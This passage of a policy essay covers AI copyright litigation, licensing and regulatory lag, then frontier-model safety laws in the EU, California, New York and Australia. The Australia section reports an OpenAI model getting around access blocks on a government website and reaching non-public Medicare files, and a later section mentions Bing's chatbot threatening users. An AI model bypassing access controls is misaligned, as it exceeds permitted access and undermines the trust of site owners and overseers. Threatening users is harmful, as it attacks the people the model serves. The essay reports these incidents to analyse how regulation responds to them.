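The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, tried to give more general guidance in a report on training, released in a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025. According to Kochetkov's summary, its main conclusion was that training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that all four factors must be weighed in each case. The office thought that research and analysis were likely to qualify, but that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing content was not, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. It accepted the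 market dilution theory, which Chhabria adopted the following month and Alsup did not. It also advised the government to let the licensing market develop before intervening.

President Trump's administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, by email the next day. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said the timing was no coincidence and linked the dismissal to Elon Musk's interest in training on copyrighted works. But the administration had already dismissed Perlmutter's superior, the Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, on 8 May. Perlmutter's dismissal may therefore have been part of a wider change of leadership at the Library rather than a response to the report. The office may also have hurried to release an unfinished report because it expected more dismissals. The order of events is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

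Perlmutter sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove her. An appeals court let her return to work in September 2025 while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to block that order, and in January 2026 the Court postponed its decision until it had ruled in two other cases about dismissals.

The administration's position on training is clearer. In July 2025 Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, a post on the law blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), quotes the department's view that training language models is "exceedingly transformative" and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory. The department also argued that judges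 should assess a model's outputs separately from its training, and that new works in the same genre do not cause the kind of harm copyright prevents.

It also argued that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage", according to the publishing journalist Andrew Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. The second argument is stronger, because a flat fee would clearly be harder for a start-up to pay, whereas American developers already lead the industry and are the main buyers of licences. But fees can also rise with revenue, as India's committee proposed, so the second argument applies to some licensing schemes rather than to payment in general.

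Sag (2026), who has filed a brief supporting fair use, thought in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department was mostly right, especially in separating training from outputs. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost four weeks after the department filed the statement. The court judged Ross's training by the purpose of the finished product, which is hard to reconcile with separating training from outputs. The statement does not bind judges, and it may not reflect a settled view across the government, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies.

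#### The New York Times case

The lawsuit the department was trying to influence could produce a more important ruling than either San Francisco case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the judge, Sidney Stein, had not decided the fair use question by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, which would come to about $32 billion at the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 per work.

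OpenAI published extracts from twenty supportive briefs on 30 October and accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news organisations told the judge the technology companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief for neither side. It thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A ruling along those lines would resemble the advice to the EU's highest court in the Like Company case, although the two legal systems approach the question differently.

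### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the training happened in Britain, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. It therefore dropped its claim about training, along with its copyright claim about outputs. Many people had expected the case to settle whether AI training infringes British copyright, but without the training claim it could not.

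Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "article" that they have reason to believe is an infringing copy. This rule is aimed at goods such as pirated discs. Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that in November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible. But she decided that a model that has never stored the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty won only a limited claim that some outputs had reproduced its trade marks. A week later the Munich court reached a different conclusion about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

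The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025), and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that an infringing copy does not have to contain the work, and that it is enough if making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright (*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*).

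If Getty wins, selling a model in Britain could be unlawful because of how it was trained abroad. The court would thereby extend British law to foreign training, which ministers had declined to do. The ruling might still affect some models more than others. Stable Diffusion resembles an imported article because people could download it, but many newer models stay on foreign servers and only their output reaches Britain. If Getty loses, British copyright owners will have little protection against training abroad unless Parliament acts. Lawyers investigating the possible Australian class action could face a similar problem.

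### The licensing market

Many owners have sold licences while the courts were deciding whether developers needed them. The known prices come from company announcements and press reports.

| Licence | Reported terms | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | The publisher |
| Reddit to Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | The platform |
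| HarperCollins to Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years | Author and publisher equally, if the author agrees |
| New York Times to Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | The publisher |

Record companies have used lawsuits to obtain licensing deals. Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno the next month. Both settlements included licences for new services, but the companies did not publish the full terms.

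These prices do not show what the right to train is worth on its own, because a news licence may also cover showing articles in a chatbot's answers, supplying new articles quickly and settling the publisher's past claims. A developer might pay for all of that even if it were sure that training was fair use. Amazon's licence from the New York Times is therefore compatible with OpenAI's argument that it never needed one.

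The market works best for owners with large, organised collections and enough money to sue. Reddit's users wrote the posts that Google pays for, but the payments go to Reddit. Freelance journalists may have signed away their rights long before AI training became an issue. Individual illustrators have little to offer that a developer can't obtain elsewhere. The HarperCollins licence shows that individual authors can be asked and paid, but it covered only selected non-fiction books whose authors already had contracts with the publisher and addresses on file.

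Small developers are at a disadvantage too. Ross closed five years before it lost its appeal, while Anthropic could pay its settlement and continue.

### What litigation does well and badly

Lawsuits have revealed much more about training data than transparency rules have. Authors learned which pirate libraries Anthropic and Meta had used because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. The EU's template for training summaries does not require that much detail. Lawsuits can also lead to compensation quickly. The *Bartz* plaintiffs sued in August 2024 and reached a settlement thirteen months later, while the British government spent about as long considering responses to its consultation.

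But the results depend heavily on who sued, where, and with what evidence. Writers whose books were listed could collect about $3,000 per title from Anthropic, before fees. The thirteen authors who sued Meta over similar conduct lost their main claim, partly because their lawyers had focused on other arguments. Kochetkov describes the American system as producing "precise but fragmentary rules available only after litigation". A statute could treat all these authors alike, although it would probably be less precise about what each company had done.

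Rulings also come late. By November 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had replaced the models in the original New York Times complaint several times. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that filtering a model's answers or making it "unlearn" a work cannot undo unlawful copying, because the infringement was complete when the developer made the copy. They conclude that developers should be able to prove where their data came from before they train. Their argument assumes that unlicensed training is unlawful, an assumption both San Francisco judges rejected on the facts before them. The argument is more convincing for pirated books, where Alsup found an infringement that no later change to the model could remove.

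If a court finds that a developer trained a widely used model unlawfully, it will have to choose a remedy. American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, but withdrawing a model would also affect the businesses and people who rely on it. Money is easier for a court to award and for the parties to agree on in a settlement. An author who wanted to refuse permission for training may win the case and still receive only a payment, because the model is already in use.

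## How quickly each kind of rule could be updated

Legislatures have been slow too. Regulatory lag is the time from a technical change until a rule addressing it takes effect. The table shows this lag in completed years and months up to 5 December 2026, taking ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the technical change. The first two columns cover the mining exceptions. A binding response is a statute or court ruling that settles some part of what copyright law requires of generative AI developers, so guidance and ministers' announcements don't count. An authoritative ruling is a ruling on generative AI by the EU's Court of Justice or, outside the EU, by an appeals court.

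| Place | Official proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | ChatGPT to first binding response | First response to authoritative ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 6 months (AI Act) | 2 years 5 months so far |
| Britain | 2 years 5 months | Under 1 month | 2 years 11 months (Getty, High Court) | 1 year 1 month so far |
| Japan | About 1 year | 7 months | None after 4 years | Not started |
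| Singapore | 2 years 7 months | 2 months | None after 4 years | Not started |
| Australia | No exception adopted | Not applicable | None after 4 years | Not started |
| United States | No exception adopted | Not applicable | 2 years 6 months (Bartz) | 1 year 5 months so far |

The starting points are not quite equivalent. Britain's is the consultation of December 2011, Japan's an advisory council's report of April 2017, and Singapore's a ministry report of January 2019. The EU's comes later in the process, with a formal legislative proposal, yet the negotiations alone took longer than the whole process in Japan. The Japanese and Singaporean parliaments each passed their bill less than three months after receiving it, so both countries spent most of the time deciding what to propose.

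The EU was nevertheless the first to bind developers of generative AI. It was already negotiating an AI bill when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so legislators could add copyright duties to it. Baroness Kidron tried to add such duties to a data bill in Britain. How soon a legislature can respond depends partly on whether it is already considering a suitable bill.

### The EU row in full

The Commission proposed the copyright directive on 14 September 2016. The European Parliament's *Copyright in the digital single market* (2016), a summary of the proposal, says the directive's purpose was to take account of technological developments. The EU adopted the directive on 17 April 2019 and gave member states until 7 June 2021 to put it into national law.

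Most member states missed the deadline. In July 2021 the Commission began proceedings against more than 20 countries over the copyright directive and a related one on broadcasting, according to *European Commission refers 11 Member States to CJEU* (Ó Fathaigh, 2023). In February 2023 it took six countries to court for reporting no measures to implement the copyright directive. Poland was the last to implement it, with a law that Bird & Bird's *Poland* dates to 20 September 2024, eight years after the Commission's proposal and almost 22 months after ChatGPT's release.

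Poland's text and data mining exception was delayed at first mainly because it was in the same directive as a much more controversial rule on platforms that host users' uploads. Wolters Kluwer's *The long and bumpy road to copyright for the digital market* recounts that Poland challenged the platform rule and published a first draft law only after losing that case in April 2022. A change of government then led to a second draft.

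The AI Act followed on 13 June 2024. Most of it was due to apply from August 2026, but legislators brought the duties on general-purpose models forward by a year because the technology was moving so fast (Radel-Cormann, *Early application of the AI Act*, 2025). The AI Office could enforce those duties only from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). A 2026 amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2026 enforcement date (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU's lag is therefore 1 year 6 months if measured to the Act's signing, 2 years 8 months if measured to when the duties applied, and 3 years 8 months if measured to when a regulator could punish a breach, or 4 years 8 months for existing models.

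The first opinion on generative AI at the Court of Justice came on 3 November 2026, about seven and a half years after the directive's adoption and 19 months after the Hungarian court sent its questions. By then, the conduct in dispute was more than two years old. According to the Court, Like Company's complaint covers Google's chatbot between June 2023 and May 2024. If the judges follow the advice to leave the training questions unanswered, even their judgment will not end the table's last interval for training.

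### Techniques for keeping rules current

Japan and Singapore did not have to amend their exceptions to cover generative AI, because the wording describes the purpose of the copying rather than a particular technology. But neither parliament has voted on whether companies may train systems that compete with the people whose work they are trained on. Purpose-based wording also leaves some borderline cases unclear. In August 2026, nearly five years after Parliament passed the law, Singapore's government was still asking whether the statute needed more examples.

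American fair use also applied from the first day, but nobody knew how it applied until judges ruled, which took two and a half years. The first two judges to rule on generative models disagreed about piracy and competition. The Ross case took about six years from complaint to appeal ruling. In principle, Congress could still overrule the courts by passing a statute.

Official guidance was quicker. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published its interpretation 15 months after ChatGPT's release, earlier than any binding response in the table, and used it to narrow what developers could safely do. Officials could revise it just as quickly, which helps keep it accurate but makes it harder to rely on for a long investment. Courts do not have to follow it, and the Japanese parliament never voted on it. American guidance was even less stable. The Copyright Office published a report accepting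 the market dilution theory 2 years 5 months after ChatGPT's release, and 16 months later the Justice Department called the theory deeply flawed.

The EU's code of practice took a little over 11 months from the call for participants to the final text, and missed the AI Act's deadline by two months. Its 13 independent drafters consulted widely, but only model developers had dedicated workshops with them, and nobody took a formal vote on the text. Britain's talks on a code also lasted about 11 months but ended without one. The outcomes probably differed mainly because of what would happen if the talks failed. EU law already imposed the duties and let the Commission write its own rules if there was no adequate code, while the British government had said only that it might legislate. A code can fill in details quickly once a legislature has settled the principle, but the British government was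 asking the two sides to settle the principle themselves.

Review clauses keep more democratic control but take much longer. Under the review clause in the European Union's copyright directive, the Commission's review could not begin until June 2026, more than seven years after adoption. The same clause required an assessment, by June 2024, of how the rules on upload platforms affected smaller services. The drafters could have set a deadline for the whole review or tied it to a major change in technology, but they set only an earliest date. The Commission could still have proposed changes sooner, though the clause gave it a respectable reason to wait.

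The review has now begun, but it may not change the directive. The European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) asked for evidence on the existing rules and on possible new legislation. A more detailed consultation, which the Commission announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, ran from 29 September to 3 November. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* reports that the Commission did not expect to reopen the directive and planned a separate law on AI. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) put any proposal in early 2027, while *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*, from the Greek copyright office (OPI), gave only the year. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*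 (2026) reports that the eleven member states publicly urged the Commission on 17 November to propose new rules.

The new law's working title includes the word "directive", so member states would again have to pass their own laws. If the Commission proposed it in early 2027 and it took as long as the 2019 directive, those laws would be due around the end of 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release.

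Britain's statutory deadline for a report was the most predictable of these techniques. Parliament gave the government nine months, and the government used all of them. The deadline gave Parliament more leverage, but it led only to a report and did not change the law.

Guidance and codes can be updated faster than statutes, but so far they have only interpreted existing rules or added detail to them. No government has used them to create a commercial exception or to make developers pay for training, and it is hard to see how one could without a statute.

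### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma that a technology is easy to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer afterwards in *The social control of technology* (1980). He used case studies to show how competition, long lead times and scale make mature technologies inflexible. He recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt when they turn out to be wrong, and did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

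The first half of the dilemma fits the history of the exceptions fairly well, except that legislators did foresee AI. Singapore's drafters put training in their definition, and according to *Copyright in the digital single market* (Madiega, 2016), a European Parliament briefing updated in June 2019, the negotiators added Article 4 to help develop data analytics and artificial intelligence. The legislators did not foresee the effect on authors, which shows that a government can name the right technology in a statute and still misjudge who will be harmed.

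The second half of the dilemma fits less well. As the dilemma would lead us to expect, none of the four places with a mining exception has repealed it or narrowed the statute since ChatGPT's release. But the technology has not become fixed. Developers replace their models every few months, so a new rule could still change what they train on next, although it could not undo copying already done. The law has become harder to change than the technology, at least in the EU, where later rules now depend on Article 4.

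Waiting has an advantage, because governments can add an exception later more easily than they can withdraw one. Australia and Britain therefore have more options than the EU. But waiting also gives some groups a reason to resist change. Publishers in countries without an exception have begun to sell training licences, and a later exception would take away some of that income. Collingridge's advice more directly supports an exception that expires unless the legislature renews it after seeing its effects. None of the four places tried this. Companies would have objected, with good reason, that they could not plan around a permission that might lapse.

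The table shows how long governments took to act, and some chose to act slowly, so it cannot establish how far the dilemma holds in general.

### Slow lawmaking and deliberate delay

A slow government is still trying to reach a decision or carry one out, whereas one that delays deliberately could decide now but prefers to wait for something. A table of intervals doesn't show the difference, so distinguishing them depends on whether the government announced that it was waiting, what it was waiting for, and whether it did any work in the meantime.

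Poland's delay in implementing the directive was a case of slow lawmaking, since EU law required it to act. The Indian committee's overdue second paper was another. The Australian Productivity Commission, by contrast, recommended a deliberate delay of three years before making any exception for AI. The EU's one-year gap between duties and enforcement was also deliberate, because legislators wrote both dates into the Act.

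In March 2026 the UK government chose to wait. "We must take the time needed to get this right," it wrote. It wanted to watch American lawsuits, transparency rules abroad, technical standards and the licensing market, and it promised further work with approximate dates. By October an MP was asking what had happened to a consultation due that summer. If a government stops doing the work it gave as its reason for waiting, deliberate delay has become ordinary slowness, and outsiders may not notice for months.

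Waiting sometimes prevented a mistake. The British government now says that any reform must ensure that rights holders can be fairly rewarded. By that standard, the country was better off without the 2022 plan, which had no opt-out. The plan's opponents deserve more credit for this than the government, since ministers had meant to go ahead.

In the EU, most of the argument in 2023 was about training. Wolters Kluwer's post on the Commission's blind spot explains why the use of works in chatbots' answers may need different rules. When a developer trains a model on billions of works, nobody can reliably measure how much each one contributed, so there is no sound basis for pricing individual licences. When a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, its operator can often trace which article it used for each answer. Most known licensing deals involve retrieval. The post therefore recommends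 a levy or collective payment for training, and describes licensing as workable mainly for retrieval. A payment law written in the months after ChatGPT's release would probably have missed this difference, because chatbots that search the web were only beginning to spread.

Delay helps only if legislators use what they learn. The same post criticizes the Commission's call for evidence for still treating "use of works by AI" as a single problem, and warns that this framing will carry over into the impact assessment and then the proposal. The EU could then spend years waiting and still write the rule it might have written in 2023. Meanwhile, developers would have kept training, and creators who wanted to be paid for it would have lost the most from the wait.

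## Whether rules for frontier models follow the same pattern

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The greatest fears about them are that they might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, or that they might act in ways their developers cannot control. Governments began writing rules about these dangers while still arguing about copyright in training data, and many of the same companies lobbied on both. Some of the safety rules passed much faster than the copyright rules, but most of them require developers to disclose and manage risks without defining which models are too dangerous to release.

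### The EU's late addition

The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as choosing between job applicants. It had no separate duties for companies whose models had many possible uses. Legislators added those during the negotiations, although France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead so that European developers could catch up with American ones. The final Act kept the duties but applied the heaviest to very few companies.

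Those duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law. Providers have to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to assess four dangers before releasing a model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Elon Musk's xAI signed this chapter but not the one on copyright, so at least one company found the safety promises easier to accept.

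Evidence is the weakest of the three explanations here. By 2023, nobody had documented a catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model, and the most obvious change since 2021 was that politicians and voters had used one. Industry pressure and competition with American developers better explain why the duties were so narrow, though neither was strong enough to remove them.

### Rules the EU postponed before they applied

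In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The process took about eight months, compared with more than two and a half years to adopt the copyright directive. The legislators had a deadline of 2 August, when the main duties for high-risk systems, which they wanted to postpone, would otherwise have begun to apply.

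Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, six years and seven months after the Commission proposed the Act. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, lists three official reasons for the delay: technical standards were not ready, the AI Office had published guidance late, and member states had too few bodies able to assess systems.

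The negotiators argued most about Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws. Products in its Section A must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, while those in Section B mainly follow their own sector's law. A&O Shearman, a law firm, reported that Parliament wanted to move every Section A category to Section B, including toys, medical devices and machinery. The Council disagreed, and Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* says the dispute delayed a deal expected in late April. Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that the eventual deal moved only machinery and changed the definition of a safety component.

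Pressure from manufacturers could plausibly explain this, but it does not explain why machinery makers got an exemption that toy and medical device makers did not. The EU had rewritten its machinery law in 2023, which may have made it easier to argue that the AI Act duplicated it. Businesses also did not get everything they wanted, and the law firm Noerr complained that the changes gave them too little relief.

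The Omnibus delayed broad rules that depended on missing standards, but it did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and Orrick notes that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. It also added narrow bans against a harm that people could already see. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026.

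### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

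OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Moving would therefore have helped a developer less than it does under copyright law.

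*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which several members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. The letter also raised concerns about American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called for an approach based on empirical evidence and objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

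Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study, which was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since the March draft. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. The report recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

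Wiener used much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of dangerous models.

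California's case fits the evidence explanation better than any other, on copyright or safety. The governor asked for research, the researchers found that the risks had grown, and the state changed course in the direction they recommended. But they also recommended outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and industry opposition was weaker than in 2024. Evidence may therefore explain why California acted, while industry pressure explains more of what the state left out.

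New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The changes also dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York copied much of California's law rather than trying to attract developers with a looser one. This also spared developers from having to follow two very different sets of rules.

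### Washington and the states

Congress has spent much of its effort on whether states should be able to make such rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that different rules in each state would slow American companies competing with China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state enforcement. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

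Anthropic had supported SB 53, but it also wanted a federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The same month, The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic responded that it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

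The dispute over replacing state AI laws with a federal standard resembles the one over applying copyright law to models trained abroad, because in both cases companies want to avoid following the strictest of many rules. A single federal standard would solve that problem whether it was strict or lax, but its effect on safety would depend on what it required. The ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 included no replacement, so it would have left developers with very few specific duties.

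### Australia after the Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on an Australian government website. It reached public and non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The public did not learn about the incident until September.

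On 10 November the government announced six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- control security during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- follow standards that change with the technology

The government's plan included the independent evaluation that California had left out, and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. But EconoTimes reports that the government had not set a date for a bill.

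The Medicare incident, though modest, apparently had much more effect than an earlier, long Senate inquiry. In November 2024, the inquiry's committee called for a law on high-risk AI that would include general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The Australian Government (2026) published its response on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later. It announced the six duties less than five months after the Medicare incident. Parliament was already interested, however. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) dates the creation of a new joint committee on AI to 20 August, before the incident became public.

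That committee wrote to Albanese in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Kwon, who had opposed SB 1047, apologised to the committee for the incident and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The committee's final report in November supported frontier training in Australia and again proposed conditions for the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Dynamic Business notes that none of the committee's recommendations is law yet.

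Conditions on training could weaken Australia's offer to developers, whom the government has been trying to attract. In September, Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that the country's cyber chief was urging Anthropic and OpenAI to train there. A developer could avoid the committee's conditions by training in Texas, just as it can avoid Australian copyright law. The six duties would be harder to avoid because they would apply to companies operating in Australia, wherever they train. The government presents these duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, the opposite of what the usual theory of regulatory competition predicts.

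### How long the safety rules took

The next table measures these rules in completed years and months. As with copyright, it uses ChatGPT's release as the technical change.

| Rule | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | ChatGPT to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 3 years 1 month | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 8 months |
| EU duties on Annex III high-risk uses | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 5 months | 5 years |
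| California, SB 53 | 8 months | 3 months | 3 years 1 month |
| New York, RAISE Act | 9 months | 1 year | 4 years 1 month |
| Australia, six duties | No bill yet | Not applicable | None after 4 years |

The first row counts from the original AI Act proposal, although legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later. SB 53 looks faster than it was because the table omits the failed first attempt, SB 1047. California took 1 year 10 months to put a rule into effect, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024.

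ChatGPT is also a less obvious starting point for measuring the lag in safety rules than in copyright rules. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that one of its models would help people make weapons. If the lag is counted from then, California's was only about seven months. On either measure, the states acted faster than the EU or Britain did on copyright exceptions. The states were adding disclosure duties, which took nothing away from a rival industry, so no group comparable to publishers or record labels stood to lose.

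### When a law would have to start

Whether these lags are too long depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable, and forecasters disagree by more than twenty years. The early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

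Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast.

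The later dates come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026 and reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about commercially available AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, give 2047.

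The latest start date for a law is the forecast date minus the law's lag. The table assumes the law must apply by the end of the forecast year.

| Forecast | Date | Latest start, three-year lag | Latest start, five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | End of 2024 | End of 2022 |
| Experts, 25 per cent chance | 2039 | End of 2036 | End of 2034 |
| Superforecasters, median | 2047 | End of 2044 | End of 2042 |
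| Experts, median | 2050 | End of 2047 | End of 2045 |

If the early forecast is right, it is already too late to start a law that takes three or five years. A three-year law had to start within about three months of Newsom's veto, and a five-year law within about a month of ChatGPT's release. A government that started on 5 December 2026 would have less than 13 months. SB 53, a disclosure law, took just under 12 months from introduction to application, so a similar law could still take effect in time, but one that took as long as the AI Act could not.

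On the later forecast, a government that expected a five-year lag and wanted to be ready by the 25 per cent date could still wait until 2034. But the forecasts describe different milestones, and dangers may appear before either one. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate. The panel expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, one model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

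Other forecasters are just as divided. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics. A government can act before deciding who is right. If it requires incident reports now and the later dates prove correct, companies will have filed some unnecessary paperwork. A long pause in development would be a much more serious mistake, so a government would need more confidence in the early dates before requiring one.

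### Whether to wait for evidence

In a 2024 statement published by Stanford RegLab, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard can stop governments from ever getting the evidence they need.

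Casper and colleagues argue, in part, that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never released a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They also point out that the statement did not list the ties that five of its authors had to for-profit companies. Those ties affect how much weight to give the authors' judgement, but they do not make the statement's argument wrong.

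Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by forbidding them to release certain models. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models or document risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence.

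The paper lists 15 such measures and records which places had them in February 2025. The EU had nine in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States each had only one in full, a government institute that studies AI. None of the places let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which, according to the paper, would encourage companies to match the best practice.

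Casper and colleagues think process rules have only minor downsides, partly because the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. But a disclosure rule does not always produce useful evidence. A company's safety framework could be as uninformative as the EU's summaries of training data if nobody outside the company can check whether staff follow it.

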